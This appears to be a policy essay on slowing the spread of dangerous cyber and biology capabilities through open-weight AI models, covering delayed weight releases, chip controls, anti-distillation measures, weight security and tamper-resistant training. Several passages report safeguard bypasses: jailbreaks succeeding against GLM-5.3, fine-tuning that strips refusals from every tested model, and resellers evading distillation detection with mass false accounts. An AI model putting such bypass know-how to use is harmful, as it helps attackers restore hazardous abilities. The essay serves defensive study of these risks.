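The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was almost the same. Moonshot launched it on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. As a safety measure, Moonshot removed attack material from the model's training data, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* summed up as "Kimi curbs cyber offense". But Moonshot had to do that before the launch, so the twelve days look like its normal schedule.

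OpenAI delayed one model for both kinds of reason, which the dates alone would not show. *OpenAI delays open-weight model launch to later this summer* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in June 2025 because its researchers had made an unexpected advance. In July he postponed it again, this time indefinitely and for additional safety tests, according to *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* (Phillips). The model came out as gpt-oss on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

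| Model | Announced or hosted | Full weights | Wait | Safety reason given for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | by 14 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | at least 2 days | No |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | Apparently not |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 days | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days | Apparently not |

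Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights only two or three days longer than the Kimi models' weights were held back. So knowing that a developer gave a safety reason doesn't help us much in judging how much extra time the public got. Z.ai might have held back the weights for a week or more anyway, in which case its concern about safety added only a few days.

A gap left for ordinary reasons can also be useful for safety. Moonshot's gap before releasing Kimi K3's weights was probably just its launch schedule, but it gave defenders an official assessment in advance, because AISI and CAISI published preliminary results four days before the weights came out. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for safety and gave defenders its own warning, but CAISI's assessment came out on 17 September, twenty days after the weights. The value of a gap to defenders depends on whether capable outsiders can test the model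 during it and publish quickly, whatever the developer's reason for leaving one.

### What Z.ai did with two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August in a post titled "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities" (quoted by the IT company noze in *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai wrote in the model card on Hugging Face that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" (*GLM-5.3*). The company had trained the model for longer on more varied tasks, including some that rewarded finding flaws in software. The model also became much better at exploiting them. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that require building working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 in two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

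In the post, Z.ai promised to release the weights two weeks after launch. In the meantime it would complete its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, and it would offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given a public safety justification for delaying a weight release. Z.ai had announced earlier models before releasing their weights, so only the safety justification was new.

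Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. At the same time, ordinary customers could use it through Z.ai's paid service, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it would lose control over how people used the model once it released the weights, so the restriction to verified users could last only two weeks.

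The model card released with the weights gives no results from the two weeks of testing, and its scores on the main cyber tests are identical to those in the launch announcement. Z.ai may still have improved the model's refusals without rerunning the capability tests. Outsiders can't tell from the card what the testing found or whether it affected the release.

Later tests suggest that any improvement in the safeguards was modest. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques. Irregular found that the model refused none of its offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

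#### The disclosure ledger

Z.ai also tried to give software maintainers a head start. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (eWeek, 2026) reported that on launch day the company opened a public ledger of flaws, listing 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Z.ai classed 1,097 of them as critical or high in severity. When noze read the ledger on 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 findings, about 2 percent. The other 2,383 were under embargo, with their details kept secret so that maintainers could fix the software first.

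These findings should not all be credited to GLM-5.3, because Z.ai attributes them to its GLM models in general and several outside organisations submitted them. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364, or 56 percent. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security firm NSFOCUS submitted another 742 between them.

Z.ai's public figures don't show how many of the flaws maintainers had fixed by 28 August. The ledger's two totals show only whether the details were public. A maintainer can fix a flaw while it is still under embargo, and a disclosed flaw may still be unfixed. The model card mentions no fixes, so there's no basis for saying that Z.ai timed the release to the repairs.

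Given normal practice in the field, most of the flaws had probably not been fixed. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote in April that his projects allow an embargo of at most 90 days and that their processes were "bursting at the seams" (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). A 90-day embargo on a flaw reported on 14 August would end on 12 November, 76 days after the weights came out. Maintainers may have had longer to fix some flaws if they received the reports well before the launch, but the ledger held an average of nine findings per project, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

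Anthropic's record suggests that repair can be slow. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. It had been reporting flaws for months, and its count may miss some patches. At the same overall rate, maintainers would have fixed about 300 of the 2,436 flaws Z.ai found.

The details of unrepaired flaws in the ledger stay secret under the embargo when the weights come out, so an attacker would have to find a flaw again before exploiting it. But GLM models had helped find these flaws, and from 28 August anyone could run the strongest GLM model on the same public code.

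#### What was already public

The hold covered only the result of Z.ai's additional training. The base model that GLM-5.3 shares with GLM-5.2 had been downloadable since June, so another developer with enough computing power and a similar training method could have started from those weights at any time. Few would have managed to produce a comparable model in two weeks, but a hold on one model can't cover everything that people may later make from its predecessor.

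According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, while it was still holding back the main model's weights. If Flash had much of the main model's hacking ability, Z.ai had already released part of what it was holding back. A developer that delays a model for safety would need to test smaller models in the same family for the same ability.

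### Who ends the wait, and on what grounds

Z.ai said it would release the weights in two weeks, after security work, and it released them on schedule. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because the tests went well or because the two weeks had passed. A rule requiring a delay would have to specify whether release depends on the date or the test results, and who judges those results.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes dividing access into tiers and having developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. Under this rule, a model stays closed until someone makes the case for opening it, and no date triggers release by default. The advantage is that a developer who finds something alarming shortly before a planned release doesn't have to go ahead with it.

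It is hard to decide what evidence should be enough to end the delay. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough further training can undo any safeguard, a developer can never show that safeguards will hold on a published model. A strict assessor would then never approve the release of a model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, and the rule would amount to prevention. A developer could instead point to changes in the outside world, for example that maintainers had repaired the flaws the model could find. Such repairs seem a better basis for the decision because they last after publication, whereas the model's refusals may not.

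A lenient assessor creates the opposite problem, particularly if the assessor is the developer. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model indefinitely in July 2025, the company itself decided when the tests were complete. It later published test results, including the comparison with other open-weight models on biological knowledge. But OpenAI was under pressure from DeepSeek and other competitors to release the model, and no outsider had the power to rule the results inadequate.

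Scheduled release would reduce the developer's control over the decision. The developer gives the model to independent evaluators, who report by a set day, and publishes the weights on a later date announced in advance. Maintainers and water companies can then plan their work around that date. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows that evaluators can produce preliminary results on hacking within a week of launch. An uplift trial in biology would take much longer, because evaluators would have to recruit people and watch them do the work.

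A schedule also needs a rule for what happens when the evaluators are late or find something serious. If the weights come out anyway, a developer gains by giving the evaluators access late or on poor terms. But if release must wait until the evaluators finish, a staff shortage at a testing institute can block a harmless model for months. One compromise is a fixed date that evaluators can postpone only once, by a set number of weeks and with published reasons. Defenders could still plan for the latest possible release date, but the weights could come out before a serious problem was solved.

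The length of the schedule matters at least as much. If a rule had required 90 days between launch and publication, matching the embargo that Stanley describes, Z.ai would have published GLM-5.3 on 12 November instead of 28 August. Maintainers would have had the longest period that his projects normally allow, and everyone who wanted to run the model privately would have waited eleven more weeks.

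In a different design, the developer keeps the frontier model closed and, after a fixed lag, publishes a small analog, a much smaller model built in the same way. Researchers could examine the analog's weights to learn how the large model works, and companies could adapt it for their own use. The release happens automatically when the lag ends, so nobody has to judge whether that particular model is safe. This makes the rule easy to run and hard to manipulate.

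A lag in months doesn't limit what the small model can do. The analog always trails the frontier, which suits a frontier target. But if a government had a fixed-capability target, the analogs would eventually acquire the ability, and the rule would allow its release on schedule. Further training could make the ability available sooner, as it did for the base model of GLM-5.2. The rule would also need a capability test, and someone would again have to decide whether the model had passed.

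For now, companies mostly set these dates themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that the Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, and that officials must have accepted the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 because they didn't stop them. If so, the government could presumably also postpone a release. A waiting period imposed by Beijing would cover most of the developers at the top of the open-weight rankings, but Amazon, Mistral and Thinking Machines could still publish an equivalent model in the meantime.

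## Slowing the developers who follow

Holding back a model doesn't prevent *substitution*, in which a competitor publishes an equivalent first. Governments and the makers of closed models can try to slow competitors who haven't agreed to wait by restricting the supply of advanced chips, stopping others from training on closed models' outputs, and protecting closed weights from theft. Nobody has measured how long any of these steps delays competitors, but the available clues suggest months rather than years.

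### Limits on advanced chips

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and has to train smaller models or train for longer. It therefore reaches a given capability later, and if it publishes its weights, the capability also becomes downloadable later. Chinese developers are short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Export controls only partly explain this shortage. Brookings also points to the companies' limited capital, which would hold them back even without the controls.

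Under the formula from Pilz and colleagues, halving a follower's computing budget puts it roughly *H* months further behind, where *H* is the number of months training costs take to halve. *H* is 6.5 in their older figures, but Kimi K2.5's short lag behind GPT-5 implies less than two. So a control that halved a rival's computing power might delay it by two months or by six.

The most concrete forecast is Moonshot's, reported by unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before, the average lag would rise by about three months, because the lag grows between releases. This estimate assumes no other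 developer publishes a better model while Moonshot is training.

Moonshot depends on overseas computing power because renting it has been an easy way around the export controls. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

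In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close this route. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a company might still be able to rent separate clusters below it. Such clusters would be little use for one huge training run but fine for experiments, which take up most of the computing budget at AI companies, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling is another way around the rule.

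China is unlikely to replace the missing chips soon. CFR, a US think tank, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nobody knows how much this delay in chip supply would delay China's AI capabilities.

#### Do chip limits backfire?

Lawfare argues that three years of escalating restrictions failed to hold China back. The gap narrowed, and trying to deny China chips may have sped this up by forcing its developers to become more efficient. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, may be an example of this efficiency. It has 750 billion parameters, but Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

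A narrowing gap doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because it might have narrowed faster without them. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (ranging from four to 14), but no one can observe what the gap would have been if China had had all the chips it wanted. Efficiency gains also spread, so if Z.ai publishes a better design, American companies with ten times the computing power can use it too. Epoch AI points out that the biggest advances, such as reasoning models, have mostly come from the companies with the most chips.

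I find the other half of the objection more worrying for delay.

 

A shortage of chips also gives a developer a reason to publish its weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity for them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model on their own chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told the magazine that limited computing power makes publishing weights more attractive but doesn't fully explain the strategy. If chip limits delay a model by three months but lead its developer to publish weights it would otherwise have kept closed, the capability becomes downloadable sooner than it would have without the limits.

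### Measures against distillation

A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how it can also use the stronger model to clean training data or grade its own model's attempts at a problem. The stronger model's owner can ban suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning or alter its outputs to make them less useful for training. The follower then has to produce the data itself, using chips or human experts it might have used for something else, which should delay its next model.

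#### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding another 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

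The White House made the most contentious accusation in July. Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 and built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, possibly in Thailand. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he did not explain how the government knew about the distillation.

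Moonshot had already told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) cited Moonshot's technical report, which credits the new architecture with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said the US had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them.

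The timing does count against the claim about Fable 5. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* concludes that Fable 5 probably came too late to contribute to Kimi K3's training. Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. But Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on output from older Claude models, and Anthropic says it traced the earlier exchanges through data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A better architecture doesn't rule out distillation either, since a developer can train an efficient model on copied answers.

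#### How much of the catching up is copying?

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The worked examples used to train the open model Olmo 3 totaled only 20 billion. That much data could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models, whereas DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made almost no difference.

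However, imitating worked examples is only an early stage of training a model to reason. The model then improves through reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for solving problems correctly and has to make most of the attempts itself. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, attributes the real leaps in capability to this stage. He suspects that Chinese developers distil mainly because it is much cheaper than paying human experts, and says China has plenty of experts who could supply the data. Without distillation, then, these developers would face higher costs and some delay, but they could continue.

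CNAS thinks distillation matters more, partly because companies in such a competitive market would hardly bother with it otherwise. But distillation is cheap, so even a modest benefit would justify it. According to CNAS, nobody has settled the question because researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

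Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation reduces the computation a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the saving is threefold, losing it would be equivalent to cutting the follower's computing budget to a third. The delay would then be roughly three to ten months, using the two values of *H* above. The three-month figure is probably too low because it comes from Kimi K2.5, which may itself have benefited from distillation.

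In one reported case of an actual delay, Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Together, the two measures may delay the model by a few months, but we can't tell from a single anonymous account how much each contributes.

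#### How developers get around the safeguards

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there buy it from resellers. CNAS describes a mature trade in which these resellers, called "transfer stations", spread requests across many false accounts and mix them with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. One reseller lists the cost of bans among its normal operating expenses. Cloud companies make detection harder still, because they sell access to the same models and some promise not to show customers' prompts to the developer.

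Hiding a model's reasoning only partly limits what other developers can gain by training on its outputs. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model on school mathematics. The model solved 3 percent of the problems after learning from questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after learning from reasoning written by closed models. Training on summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than training on the full version. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes giving authorised users the original reasoning and everyone else an edited version that is harder to learn from. It adds that providers may also need access controls and monitoring, which brings back the problem of false accounts.

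Developers can also learn from one another's open-weight models. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). If one developer copies a skill from a closed model and releases the resulting model's weights, others can copy the skill from that model without using false accounts to access the closed one.

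A closed developer could avoid most distillation of its strongest models by not selling access to them, but it would lose revenue, and many defenders would lose the tools they need to prepare. Legal measures are less drastic but incomplete. US export controls did not cover large-scale distillation as of June (Osmonbekov, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions in July, but resellers can reopen under new names.

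### Protecting closed weights from theft

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights doesn't need the chips or data to train it. If the thief posts the weights online, anyone can download the model that day. A spy agency would more likely keep the weights to itself, and defenders would then face the model's capabilities early without knowing it.

Weight security therefore prevents a sudden loss of time but doesn't add any. How much time a theft could remove depends on when it happens. On AISI's figures for hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, counted from public release. A theft just after training could eliminate both that lag and the months between training and release. There seems to be no published estimate of how many months better security saves on average, which would also require knowing how likely a theft is.

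Weight security only has to protect a given capability until someone publishes an equivalent model, so it is a more realistic way to delay other developers than to stop them permanently. But companies can guard the weights well and still lose much of their lead, because distillation doesn't require access to them.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November chip rule also repealed a US export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The repeal probably changes little, since the government had never enforced the control and a licensing requirement wouldn't stop anyone from stealing the weights.

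### Old capabilities and other developers

Toner argues that chip controls can't stop someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit who can build the enormous clusters that train frontier models. The November rule fits her distinction. Mozilla's recommended setup for running Kimi K3 starts at 64 chips, less than a tenth of the rule's threshold, and the rule doesn't apply to a criminal group renting chips in Europe.

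The threshold is too high to stop a company from training an older frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for a large training run, 750 of them could do that in about five months. Chip limits can delay the first open-weight model with a dangerous skill, but the access effect makes them less effective each year at keeping other developers from reaching the same skill.

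They also leave out developers in other countries. On Raschka's measure of general capability, Amazon's Ergo trailed the closed models at its release by about 12 weeks more than the best Chinese open-weight model did at the time. If Chinese developers had published nothing and Ergo had been the best alternative, defenders would have gained less than three months. The gain might have been smaller if Mistral's latest model is better than Ergo, or larger if Western developers such as Thinking Machines rely on Chinese models for some of their training data.

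## Making dangerous skills harder to recover from public weights

A developer can also publish a model on time but leave out the dangerous skill. Anyone who wants the skill then has to wait for another model that has it or retrain the downloaded one to add it. *Tamper resistance* is the amount of effort this retraining takes. The developer delays the dangerous skill for as long as the retraining takes, whether that is a weekend or six months, while hospitals and safety researchers get the rest of the model at once.

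Refusal training does very little to make dangerous skills harder to recover, because the knowledge stays in the weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* and got every one to comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge from finished models, an approach called unlearning. Developers of unlearning methods often report that the methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have found that even the best fail within several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights).

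### Deep Ignorance

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start may work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a training set and then trained several models from scratch.

The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 92 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then separates the remaining documents that are about hazardous biology from those that only use words like "pathogen". The filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. This share should be smaller for a larger model, because filtering a document takes the same amount of computation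 regardless of which model is trained on it. For Ergo, which has 55 billion active parameters, it would be about 0.1 percent.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged. This removed more than 8 percent of the documents, many of them harmless.

The models were small and not very capable, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training data. The team tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than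 chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge or common sense.

Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on threat-related biology text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The team also tried ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles, as a company might do with its own documents. The filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from it, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

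Filtering offers much less protection when the user supplies the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on who finds the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can look up the right paper could read it without a model's help. But a model can explain the paper to a reader who wouldn't otherwise understand it, and models increasingly do the searching. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks background knowledge might also search less well. Casper and colleagues know of no one who has tested this in large models.

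### What restoring the knowledge costs

Computing costs alone would deter almost nobody with a serious purpose. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost a little over $100 if a chip rents for $3 to $4 an hour. The same amount of training on a model with Ergo's 55 billion active parameters would take about eight times as much computation and cost roughly $1,000. It would also require someone who could run a model of that size on many chips at once. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* did not restore the missing knowledge, but continuing for a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost.

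Good training data is probably much harder to get. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to develop. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect suitable material, and perhaps more for truly dangerous information. If so, most of the delay comes from the months an expert would spend collecting it. This is a guess, though, because no one has measured how data quality affects how much knowledge is recovered.

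### Removing information does not guarantee resistance

The 10,000-step figure applies to one kind of attack, and a cleverer attacker might need far fewer steps. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues asked in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* whether a developer could rule out such a shortcut by showing that the weights contain no information about the harmful data.

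Call the amount of remaining information *I* and the number of training steps an attacker needs τ. A guarantee would be a formula *B* such that

*B*(*I*) ≤ τ

for every model and every attack under consideration. The trouble is that two models can contain the same information and give the same answers, yet learn at very different speeds. *B*(*I*) can't be larger than τ for the fastest learner among them. Rosati and colleagues constructed a model with *I* = 0 that recovers the harmful ability in a single step. So *B*(0) can be at most 1, which is no protection at all.

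The researchers also trained each of the published *Deep Ignorance* models for 293 steps on biology questions and measured its accuracy on them. The unfiltered model reached 68.9 percent and the filtered one 58.5 percent. After an adjustment that took little compute and left its initial answers unchanged, the filtered model reached 69.3 percent. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

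They conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect", which seems too strong for an experiment of 293 steps with three repetitions. A model can also memorise the questions it trains on. On questions held back from training, the adjusted filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60, so filtering may still have helped, although a gap of that size could be chance. The result doesn't contradict the finding that filtered models initially lack the filtered knowledge, but it does undermine any plan that treats 10,000 steps as a minimum.

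### One model with removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for vetted users, but would then pay for two training runs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to get both models from one run. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

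The GRAM method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the shared part of the network learns from them only some of the time. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module and publish the rest, while vetted researchers use the complete model through a monitored service.

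The team measures what remains with a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. In a small experiment on children's stories, the ratio was 0.99 for a topic whose module the researchers had kept and 0.61 for one whose module they had deleted. Models trained on filtered data scored 0.99 on a topic that was kept and 0.65 on one that was filtered out. A model that scores 0.61 is still far from ignorant of the topic, because stories about different topics have much in common.

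Roland and colleagues then trained models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM removed each subject about as well as filtering did, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The difference in ability between models trained with and without the sensitive data grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. With four sensitive subjects, one training run replaced five, so training took a fifth as much compute.

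The test of GRAM's tamper resistance used about half a million tokens of further training, compared with roughly 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers expect an attacker with substantially more data to recover part of the knowledge. Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to the mixture-of-experts design, which many of the largest open-weight models use. A model with this design, such as Ergo, contains many blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The proposed method moves hazardous knowledge into newly added experts, which the developer removes before publishing the model.

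### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has already tried removing a skill from a leading open-weight model. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that hacking material had gotten into both the text and the practice tasks it was using in the later stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed this material and kept the general programming tasks.

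Moonshot's precautions made its published model worse at hacking than it could have been, but the model is still far better at it than the previous one, Kimi K3. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the published model scored 81 percent, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Kimi K3 scored 33 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

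Judging by these scores, the removal caused a delay of roughly two to four weeks at Moonshot's pace of progress. Moonshot launched the two models 99 days apart, and without the precautions the score would have risen by 57.5 points in that time. At a steady rate, the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up represent about 16 days of progress. Points are harder to gain near the top of a test, and a calculation that allows for this by using the log-odds of success gives about 27 days.

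Even that may overstate the protection, because attackers can try again. If a second attempt succeeded on half of the tasks the model failed the first time, the score would return to 90.5 percent.

Moonshot also cut the hacking tasks late in the model's development. K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). As with GLM-5.3, that base was already public, so another developer could train it on those tasks.

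Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". As closed models get better at hacking, Moonshot can publish models that are better at it too and still meet this aim. That gives little protection to a water company that attackers could already have harmed with Kimi K3. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers say how much a safety measure changed their model. The removal doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much, as K3.1 Pro went on to lead the open-weight rankings.

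### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Casper and colleagues find that filtering seems to work when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for niche scientific topics and tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. For example, a model can't easily work out from general text which mutations make a particular virus spread through the air.

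Hacking depends more on skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to follow what the code does and notice where it can go wrong, as a good programmer does when fixing bugs. A developer who removed everything that teaches this would no longer have a useful coding model. Z.ai saw the effect of this overlap when GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. Moonshot's 81 percent figure also suggests that most of the skill survives when a developer removes only the obvious attack material.

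Hacking skills are probably also easier to restore than biology skills. A model can learn to hack by trial and error, without expert examples, if software automatically checks whether its exploits work. In biology, someone usually has to run an experiment to check the model's answer. A shortage of good data may be the main obstacle to restoring a filtered biology model, but it is a smaller obstacle to restoring hacking skills.

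Defenders would also lose more, because they have to find a program's flaws before they can repair them. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. Removable modules could in principle give this ability back to vetted defenders, but there is little evidence that they work for hacking skills. GRAM's cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such text. A model could get worse at predicting it and remain just as good at breaking into computers.

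### What researchers still don't know

Casper and colleagues, whose first two authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several concern filtering. Developers don't know how well it works across many languages or for images and video, whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data, or whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) worry in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a larger model could learn dangerous skills from even a small amount of material the filter missed. A developer may also discover a filtering mistake only after a long training run and have to start again. One attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and outsiders can't tell why, because developers rarely say how much they removed.

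Other problems on the list concern testing. Researchers have no standard set of attacks, and a safeguard that withstands one attack often fails against another. To the reviewers' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful uses before release. The reviewers are also unsure whether models can be made resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier, given how cheap retraining is.

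### Which attackers it stops

How hard it is to recover a dangerous skill from public weights depends on what the attacker lacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Filtering biology data out of a model's training set should hinder someone with little technical skill or biological knowledge. Refusal training barely hinders this person, because they can download a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. With a filtered model, they would have to find and recognise the missing information themselves.

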